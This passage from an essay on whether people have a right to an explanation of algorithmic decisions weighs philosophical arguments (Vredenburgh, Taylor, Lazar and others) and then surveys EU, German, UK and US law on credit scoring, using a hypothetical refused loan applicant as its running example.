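Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on the discretion of powerful people and institutions. Such a limit is a burden on them and sometimes on third parties, so it needs a justification. Hers has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
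2. Opaque decision-making threatens that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, meaning that they protect it better than the alternatives.
4. The cost of providing them is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the requirement.

Informed self-advocacy consists of the abilities to tell those who make the rules what one's interests are, to plan one's own conduct around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability. Mira has little reason to spend years building a good payment record if a clerical error could wipe it out and she couldn't correct it.

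In *The Trial*, Josef K. has no say in the law, does not know what it forbids, and cannot answer a charge nobody will name. Vredenburgh thinks this is why the ending feels both arbitrary and inevitable. Sarah Bax's dismissed colleagues were in a milder version of his position, since they could not tell whether the model had assessed them wrongly or what they should have done differently in the classroom.

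The argument covers only institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchical institution, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules is scattered among many offices. A non-voluntary institution either coerces people or distributes goods that they can hardly do without. On this account, a chess club that turns someone away owes her no explanation, but a bank may well owe her one if people need credit to study or buy a home. Vredenburgh argues that within such institutions, self-advocacy is a condition of legitimacy and fairness. Most people accept that a state may punish only those who had a chance to obey the law. Similarly, a competition for jobs is unfair if only some of the applicants can find out how to qualify.

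### What the right would give Mira

Vredenburgh argues that Mira has a claim right to an explanation, which means that the bank has a duty to give her one. The bank owes her two kinds of rule-based explanation. The normative explanation gives the bank's reasons for its rule, so that she can object to the rule or to its use in her case. The causal explanation helps her plan by stating the rule and general facts about what causes the outcome that the rule is meant to predict.

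Those causal facts concern borrowers, not the model. If keeping debts low relative to income helps people repay, Mira can act on that to become a safer borrower and raise her score. Acting on a counterfactual about the model's output might raise her score without making her a safer borrower. Vredenburgh gives the comparison of universities that climb a ranking by adding recreational facilities, which may do little for their students' welfare.

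The right also includes access to free experts and advocates, because few people have the time or knowledge to study every institution that affects them. When Indiana piloted an automated system for welfare eligibility, people received denial notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Before the pilot, they could phone a caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An expert who deals with many applicants can also notice patterns that no single applicant could see.

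This content is more about rules than individual cases, which could be a problem for Mira. If the missed payment in her file belongs to someone else, she won't learn that from an explanation of the rule. Vredenburgh does allow for more personal explanations where credit matters greatly to people's lives. She thinks such explanations matter less where the government makes banks use several different scoring models, presumably because someone who fails under one may pass under another.

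### Whether something else would protect people better

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a single bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that political power needs reasons all citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. Two of these objections, that explanations are superfluous and that other means are better, count against the third premise.

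*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) had already given practical reasons for doubt. A right to explanation leaves it to individuals to challenge bad decisions, and very few people have ever used their existing right to see the data organisations hold on them. An explanation also tends to come after the harm. US courts had used risk scores for years before evidence emerged that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

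Vredenburgh answers such objections with the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. He never got an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh asks us to imagine other Kyles whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would not have realised that a red score was anything to complain about, so Behm's complaint does not show that evidence is enough without an explanation.

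The example shows that raw evidence is of little use to most people, but it doesn't show that each of them needs an explanation. A regulator could discover that a test screens out people with bipolar disorder even if no applicant understood the test. A regulator is less likely to notice that Mira's file contains a stranger's missed payment, because one such error barely affects the statistics for thousands of applicants.

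Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but reply that these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Rarity seems a poor reason to deny the right when nobody can pick out the rare cases in advance. Until Mira hears why the bank refused her, she can't tell whether hers is one of them. Courts let all defendants see the evidence against them for much the same reason, even though most of it is sound.

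Another reply is that explanations are valuable for more than their results. In *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh argues that understanding how the social world works helps people reflect on how they relate to institutions central to their lives. An audit that prevented every unfair outcome would not give them this understanding. The argument is more convincing for someone who works under an algorithm's instructions every day than for someone who once applied for a loan.

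Vredenburgh presents the right to an explanation as one of several rights that support each other, and does not claim that explanations are enough. Mira could have a perfect explanation and still be unable to contest the decision, as *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out. Vredenburgh adds that it is sometimes better to give people more ways to obtain a good than to explain the rules for getting it.

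### Whether anyone can supply the explanation

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would help people check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and identify wider social harm. She objects that such explanations may not exist, in which case they cannot be the means of protection that the third premise requires.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she lacked a long history of borrowing. That may be all she needs to plan her next application, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why a long history matters. It might be evidence of responsible borrowing or merely a sign of wealth. According to Taylor, she is now asking for a reason, and an automated system no more has reasons than a cloud does, so it is misguided to ask it for one. The lender may have reasons, but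 lenders often keep them secret. In complex systems, Taylor adds, it may be impossible even to establish which facts made a difference.

She also attacks the fourth premise, arguing that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

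The best reply is that the demand for reasons is addressed to people at the lender, not to the software. Someone there decided to use borrowing history, or to keep it after it proved useful in training, and that person can say why. If they can only cite a correlation, the applicant has learned something she can object to. Secrecy doesn't make an explanation impossible, because a law can require the lender to disclose its reasons. Counterfactual tests can often show what made a difference, even in a network that nobody understands as a whole. These points also answer much of Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that explanations are impossible to obtain.

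Examining outcomes is also a poor substitute for explaining decisions for some purposes. Figures on refusals by income group would not help Mira work out what to do before she applies again. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve autonomy and the other goods she lists.

Vredenburgh's own defence of the fourth premise raises a harder problem. Simple explanations may leave out what matters, detailed ones are useless to most people, and writing one for each person would cost too much. She responds that decision-makers need only give a high-level description of the rules. If the model is too complex to have obvious rules, they can build a simpler one and check that its outputs match the original's on new cases. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) interprets her as accepting somewhat inaccurate explanations if they are suited to the stakes. But a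 simplified model of this kind misled the rejected student in Babic and Cohen's law school example.

Vredenburgh has a stricter rule for high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements. The institution may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no opportunity to understand how to meet its rules. For benefits, she accepts more abstract explanations, provided that all applicants are equally well placed. The explanation a loan applicant is owed therefore depends largely on whether a loan is an entitlement or a benefit. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses US law, but Mira's bank would probably disagree.

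### Criteria that have to be discovered

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, also reject the fourth premise, but on the ground that requiring explanations would make decisions worse. An explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance. A director casting a play, for example, may not know what she wants until she hears an actor read. If she had to publish criteria that rejected actors could check, she would probably choose a worse cast. Cordasco and Véliz find this conflict in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general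 right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases.

Their argument seems to rule out a right that covers every important decision. It is much weaker against a right limited to decisions by banks and benefits agencies. A lender knows it wants its loans repaid, and a benefits agency applies rules that a legislature wrote. Hiring is harder to classify, since some employers know exactly what they need and others find out during interviews.

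Explanations can also help decision-makers find good criteria, which might improve accuracy over time. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) points out that large decision systems divide the work among people who set goals, develop criteria and apply them to cases. These people have to explain things to one another, and an inscrutable tool can disrupt that. If the bank's managers cannot find out why a model penalises people who have recently moved house, they will struggle to judge whether the penalty serves their goals.

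### Trust and consideration

An argument from trust starts with the consent that companies seek before using someone's data. Kim and Routledge observe in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that consent must be informed, but that nobody can predict everything a learning system will do with the data. The person's consent is therefore incomplete when she gives it. To complete it, the company has to assure her that it can be trusted with what neither of them can foresee. Kim and Routledge argue that the company's willingness to explain itself afterwards contributes to this assurance in a way that nothing else does.

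Kim and Routledge distinguish a remedial explanation, for people whom the company has harmed or wronged, from an updating explanation, for users who have not been harmed but want to know whether to go on trusting it. Their main example of a remedial explanation is the Apple Card. In 2019 Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth the size of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, which developed the card with Apple, said that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think she should have learned which features produced her limit. Lui, Lamb and Durodola, in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, also use Kim and Routledge's idea of incomplete consent to argue for a statutory right for borrowers.

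Unlike Vredenburgh's argument, this one applies even to companies that people could easily avoid. Its weakness is that it depends on consent. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where a decision-maker does not need consent. Welfare and tax agencies often do not need it.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe decision subjects duties of consideration, which concern how a decision is made rather than what happens afterwards, and that using an automated system sometimes violates them. Some of these duties are epistemic, meaning that they concern how the decision-maker handles evidence, and others are practical. Suppose that Mira attaches a letter in which the credit bureau admits its mistake, but the bank's model cannot take letters into account. The bank has then ignored evidence that it had. It could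 honestly explain this to her, but it would still not have considered her case properly. On this view, she has a complaint even if she never asks why she was refused, and the remedy is for the bank to read the letter.

### What the public is entitled to know

All of these arguments concern the person affected by the decision. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those who govern by algorithm owe explanations mainly to the political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Good results are not enough to justify it. Those who hold power must normally also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, which comes from being authorised by the people they govern.

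From this, Lazar derives a publicity requirement: the people who authorise power must be able to determine whether its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. Limits on power do little good if nobody can tell whether the powerful observe them. Authorisation also resembles consent, which is worth little from someone who doesn't know what she is consenting to. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer system that keeps no record of its choices. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you have no way to find out whether she is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority.

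To meet the requirement, an agency must be able to show what rules its system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change would have reversed a decision, and who approved its use. The agency does not have to explain every decision, but it must be able to when asked. The explanation must make sense to a reasonably competent citizen. If publishing the details would help people cheat, the agency can explain them in confidence to elected representatives.

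This version does not leave individuals to do all the work, but it helps Mira less, because the public could rightly conclude that a lending system is sound while the error in her file remains. Lazar regards his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's, and each does seem incomplete without the other. His argument is also weaker for banks than for public agencies. A private company that merely has society's permission to operate must be able to show that permission, but Lazar leaves open whether the full procedural standards apply to it.

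In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk agrees that governments must explain themselves to the public, but warns that some explanations increase governments' power. She imagines parents learning from a child protection algorithm that they must move house or give up alcohol to keep their child. The parents now know how to keep their child, but they have to reorganise their lives around the output of a system they cannot question. Pamuk proposes that governments justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics.

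Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) likewise favour justification over transparency, and argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct. But some decisions are not correct, and Lazar notes that explanations may matter most when a decision was unjustified. In that case, an honest official can only explain how the decision came about.

### A more accurate model or an explained one

Suppose the readable rule at Mira's bank wrongly refuses 60 of every 1,000 applicants, and a neural network nobody can explain would wrongly refuse 50. If only outcomes matter, the network seems clearly better. Similarly, most patients would prefer a treatment nobody understands to a well-understood one that works less well.

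Lazar replies that the medical case is unusual. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. Mira's interests differ from the bank's, and she has no particular reason to trust it. The bank also cannot easily check its own figures, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The numbers 60 and 50 would be estimates, and the bank would be asking Mira to accept them without an explanation.

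A model's accuracy can also differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI system that was 86% accurate, largely because they usually kept their first answer when it disagreed. In another study, 181 recruiters evaluated job candidates with AI help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

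These results are a good reason to distrust accuracy figures, but a weaker argument for explanations. Buijsman reports that showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals has brought little or no improvement, although a few studies found benefits from explanations designed for the task. The findings also don't apply to a bank that lets software decide alone.

Explanations could still narrow the gap by helping people correct mistakes. If nobody refused by the network gets the decision reversed, the readable rule does better once more than 10 of its 60 wrongly refused applicants get theirs reversed. That is one in six, which may be too much to hope for, because few people would challenge the bank and many of the 60 will have accurate files that resemble those of people who default. An explanation would not help these applicants prove that they would have repaid.

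Judged only by outcomes, then, the network might well be better. The case for the readable rule has to rest partly on what people can do for themselves under it. This seems enough to outweigh a small and uncertain gain in accuracy, but it would not outweigh a large gain that independent researchers had measured, especially if lives depended on it. The bank may not have to choose, since Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. He recommends using opaque AI only in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

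### Whether people meet the same standard

People often do not know why they decided as they did, and some of their explanations are rationalisations. If society tolerates this in loan officers, it may seem unfair to ask more of software. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly complain that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy.

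Lazar answers that institutions can explain their decisions without anyone looking into an official's mind. They can state which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who had the authority to decide. The same is true in science policy, where a drug regulator may approve a medicine without knowing how it works but can still say which trials it relied on and what standard of proof it applied. A bank can give the same kind of explanation for its use of an opaque model. The complaint of unequal treatment is therefore strongest against people who demand to know how the model works internally.

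Vredenburgh's argument also applies to human officials, and she points out that British employers must already give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. Taylor is right that nobody used to demand so much of bank managers, but that may only show that too little was demanded of them.

There are also grounds for holding a model to a higher standard than any one official, because a flaw in a model affects everyone it scores, while a loan officer's strange prejudice affects only the applicants who come to her desk. Lazar gives the example of Northpointe, whose risk score US courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. Its chief executive could change decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, which is more influence over bail than any single judge ever had.

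## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Legislators and courts have had to decide what people like Mira are owed while philosophers still argue about it. In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers many kinds of automated decisions. US federal law has no general equivalent, but since the 1970s it has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

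### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention explanations.

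Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR all require an organisation that makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for her. The organisation must provide this without being asked, whether it collects the data from her (Article 13) or gets it elsewhere (Article 14), and she can also request it (Article 15). Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists a right to obtain an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation, but they create no duties of their own.

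In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The European Parliament had wanted such a right in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the preamble, presumably on purpose. Organisations send the notices required by Articles 13 and 14 before making a decision, so these notices can only describe the system in general. Article 15 repeats the wording, so Wachter and her co-authors thought it required nothing more.

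Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who gets it, and that she needs enough of it to use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system and explaining a decision are as separate as the other side assumed. For example, if Mira has the bank's formula and her own three figures, she can work out her score of 64.

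That last point is right about Mira's formula but less convincing for a neural network, because nobody could learn from a general description of the network in a privacy notice how it treated one applicant. The point about contesting is harder to dismiss, because it makes little sense to give Mira a right to challenge a refusal and then let the bank withhold everything she would need to do so.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

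The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, largely settled the dispute in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment of the customer's creditworthiness by a specialist company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, because it had neither given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, was unsure what the company had to do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

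The Court answered that the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The person is entitled to learn which of her data went into the decision and how the controller used them, in a form that lets her understand and challenge the decision. Selbst and Powles had therefore read the GDPR more accurately, at least as the Court now interprets it.

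The word "actually" seems to rule out some software-generated explanations. A bank that gave Mira an acceptable reason instead of the real one would not be describing what it applied. An approximation such as LIME's is also risky wherever it differs from the model. The Court suggested the safer method of telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, with Chris Russell later in 2017. But the Court wrote only that it "could" be appropriate and left open which changes the controller should mention, so Mira's bank could choose between her payment record, her income and her address.

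The Court said that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. This is plainly right for a large model. Even Mira's bank, whose formula is short enough to read, would be wise to add a few sentences showing how the formula turned her figures into a 64.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court also ruled that a country may not have a blanket rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A controller that believes the information contains a trade secret, or protected data about other people, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This prevents a company from deciding for itself what to keep secret, but a customer who wants a phone may not be willing to wait for the decision.

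Counterfactuals can also reveal a simple formula. Suppose the bank tells Mira that she was 6 points short and that either 12,000 euros more income or three more years at her address would have been just enough. By dividing 6 by 12 and by 3, she can work out two of the bank's three weights, 0.5 points per thousand euros and 2 points per year. A few counterfactuals about a neural network would reveal almost nothing of the kind. A bank with a readable rule therefore has more reason to worry about revealing its secrets than one whose model nobody understands. This gives banks an incentive to use opaque models, even though the law is meant to promote intelligible decisions.

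### The SCHUFA judgments

The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and national courts apply it to the cases before them. In Germany the main disputes have concerned SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. It holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA compares a person's data with that of people who had similar data in the past, calculates how likely the person is to pay, and sends the result to banks, shops and other customers. In 2014, under the law that preceded the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to keep its method secret.

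The same court decided four new cases on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them in detail. A man had asked SCHUFA for his data and received a letter dated 4 October 2023, with a table of all the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months. Beside each score were a probability that he would pay and a rating for each type of data. The probabilities sent to the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why they differed. He also had a "base score" of 20.22%.

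The man sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated these figures. A court in Chemnitz dismissed this part of his claim, but the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly agreed with him. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced his score and to explain how informative the score was. SCHUFA appealed, even though it did not have to reveal the algorithm itself.

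The Federal Court allowed SCHUFA's appeals in all four cases, setting aside the Dresden judgments wherever they had gone against the company. It did so mainly because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had actually harmed the claimants. The Federal Court accepted that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA makes it automatically, which follows from a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice. But the right to an explanation also requires a significant effect on the person. In the Federal Court's view, there is such an effect only if a third party relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with that person.

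SCHUFA also won some smaller points. It maintains that it calculates the base score only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to anyone else. If that is true, nobody is entitled to an explanation of it under this provision. The court found two of the Dresden orders too vague: the one about criteria with the "strongest" influence and the one about how informative the score was. It added that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how scientifically reliable a scoring model is.

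The court's written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. A refused customer can rarely prove what happened inside a bank, so the court made her case easier to prove. She has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. SCHUFA's own letters help the customer because they list the dates on which it sent out scores.

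Rijo (2026) notes in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers. The judges were also not persuaded by the argument that German banking law obliges banks to check creditworthiness themselves. According to Pfitzer, they replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

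If the score was decisive, letters like those of 2023 do not explain enough. They list the types of data and rate each one on a scale from "++" to "--". SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against one another. It must also address obvious discrepancies, such as scores that differ widely. It does not have to disclose a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, but it cannot refuse to explain the weighing merely by calling it a trade secret.

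If Mira's bank rated her income "+" and her payment record "-", she would know which of them counted against her but not by how much. To explain how it weighs them, the bank would have to tell her that one missed payment takes away as many points as 20,000 euros of income add, or as five years at the same address add. The court did not prescribe a form for the explanation, so SCHUFA may try to use only words such as "more" and "much more". That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to explain a gap like the one between 2% and 22%.

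The four cases now return to Dresden, where the judges have to check, for each score, whether an unfavourable decision followed and whether SCHUFA can rebut the presumption. They also have to find out whether SCHUFA really kept the base score internal. The claimants have to reword the two requests that were too vague. Three years after the letters, the four claimants still do not know what SCHUFA will have to tell them.

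### Must someone suffer a refusal first?

The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier proof that the judgments allow, which she compares to inferring lightning from thunder. For years, she writes, banks blamed SCHUFA for refusals while SCHUFA insisted that the banks had decided. But she considers it a serious mistake that people who only want to know how SCHUFA rates them must now wait until they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, this reduces the right of access from a means of self-determination to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

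Her complaint fits Vredenburgh's argument that people need to know the rules to plan their lives around them. But the court's reading of the GDPR is hard to fault, because Article 15 ties the duty to Article 22, which requires a significant effect. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had reached a similar conclusion on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the bureau to explain it. The lower court found that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or on invoice. The bureau's lawyers questioned whether it was enough that the bureau might have contributed to an automated decision in some way at some point. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's decision because that court had never established that the man was refused in this way.

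Changing this would probably take new legislation. The notices under Articles 13 and 14 arrive before a refusal but tend to be general. Mira would learn from them that the bank scores her payment history, but not that one missed payment lowers her score by ten points.

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which came into force on 20 November 2026, changed what may go into a score. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), an article on a business news site, reports that scores may no longer draw on age, gender, names, account movements or address data. If Mira's bank is German, it may have to stop counting how long she has lived at her address, although it isn't obvious that this is address data. In the SCHUFA cases, according to Rijo, the number of addresses a person had used was classed as general data, separate from address data.

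The new section also covers less than it might appear to. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint decision by Germany's data protection authorities of 26 November, describes it as a further exception to the prohibition in Article 22. The section applies directly only to automated decisions. If a person makes the decision with the help of a score, the bank needs a different legal basis for the scoring, and the authorities expect the bank to take the same list of unsuitable data into account. Banning a feature protects people who would never have asked for an explanation, but Mira learns nothing from the ban about how the bank uses the remaining features.

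### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer gives an applicant's file real thought, the decision can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the regulation's guarantee of an explanation then no longer applies. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Under Article 86 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a deployer must give an explanation if it based a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decision was not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

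The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many of those used for recruitment and access to public services. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. An explanation of the system's role is useful where a human took part in the decision. Mira could ask whether the loan officer ever departs from the score, which she could not learn from the formula alone. The explanation of the main elements may be less detailed than what the GDPR requires after Dun & Bradstreet, since it need not include how the bank weighed them. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right, so it mostly adds cases that the GDPR misses.

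It is less clear when the right began. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, because the technical standards and many of the authorities were not ready. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, gives the new date for systems on the list as 2 December 2027. It lists the postponed duties as those in the first three sections of Chapter III, which cover matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the natural reading the delay does not affect it and it has applied since 2 August 2026.

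A bank could still object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so no system on the list counts as high-risk before December 2027. Mira could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which includes credit scoring. Her reply seems better, because otherwise the legislature would have left a right in force for sixteen months before anyone could use it. But a court may have to decide the point, and an applicant who relies only on Article 86 before then takes a risk.

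Mira's bank might also deny that its formula is AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of simple methods such as linear regression. It would be strange if the bank escaped Article 86 because its model was easy to explain. Mira would lose little, though, because the rules on consumer credit apply whether or not the formula counts as AI.

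### Rules for consumer credit in the EU

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, apart from mortgages. If a lender uses any automated processing of personal data to assess an applicant, she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the result.

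For loans, the directive closes two gaps in the GDPR. It applies even when a loan officer is involved, because automated processing need not be the sole basis of the decision. It also requires the lender itself to give the explanation, which makes it harder for the lender and a credit bureau to send Mira back and forth.

Lenders must provide some of the information without being asked. A lender that refuses an application must promptly tell the applicant that it has done so, that it used automated processing, and that she has a right to a human assessment. If the refusal was based on a search in a credit database, the lender must also name the database, report what the search found and say which categories of data it took into account. That would be enough for Mira to discover a missed payment that isn't hers. A directive takes effect through national legislation, so the exact wording she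 could rely on depends on her country.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that it lists the conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An organisation could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus, and it had not changed the law by late November 2026, when the Datenschutzkonferenz still referred to Article 22 as a prohibition. It would make automated refusals easier to justify, but would not remove the Article 15 duty to provide meaningful information about them.

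### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now generally permits them, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records.

In return, the organisation must have the safeguards listed in Article 22C in place. It must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can add detail through regulations under Article 22D. A bank might claim to have given Mira "information about the decision" by telling her that software had refused her. But she would still have the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved",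 because the UK's version of Article 15 has kept those words.

British courts don't have to follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which came after Britain left the EU. They may take it into account, and they would need a good reason to give the same words a weaker meaning. Until a court or the regulator's final guidance settles the matter, the British right to an explanation is less certain than the European one. British consumer law has a more dependable rule that a lender refusing a regulated loan because of information from a credit bureau must tell the applicant so and provide the bureau's contact details.

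### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US approach is older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The notice must state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision, so American lenders have no reason to argue about what counts as automated.

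The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The regulation expressly bars a lender from merely citing its internal standards or reporting that the applicant's score was too low. Mira's letter would therefore be unlawful if the only reason it gave were "You scored 64 and needed 70." According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would be puzzled that it mattered.

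The commentary requires much less in other respects. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In one of the commentary's examples, which matches Mira's case, the notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Mira would not learn from that phrase how many more years she needed, or even that she needed more.

The commentary also accepts different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. These are close to the two comparisons that gave Mira different SHAP values. If the bank compared her with the average applicant, it would give her missed payment and her address as reasons in its letter. If it compared her with the applicant who just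 passed, it would give only the missed payment. Either letter would be lawful, and the bank would not have to name the comparison it used.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In the first, from 2022, the bureau warned that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it added that lenders may not tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form if that box does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

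The duty that the circulars interpreted remains after their withdrawal, because the Act and the regulation created it. A lender whose model is too complicated to yield specific reasons still has no exemption. But lenders no longer have a clear warning, and they may reasonably infer that the bureau is less interested in pursuing them.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal is based at least partly on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute any errors in it. Outside credit, federal law has many more gaps. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not have helped Kyle Behm, for example, because it does not apply to employers who turn down job applicants. Some states, including Colorado, have passed broader laws.

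### What Mira would receive

The table assumes that the loan officer merely confirmed the score and that the missed payment came from a credit bureau.

| Law | When it applies | What Mira would learn |
|---|---|---|
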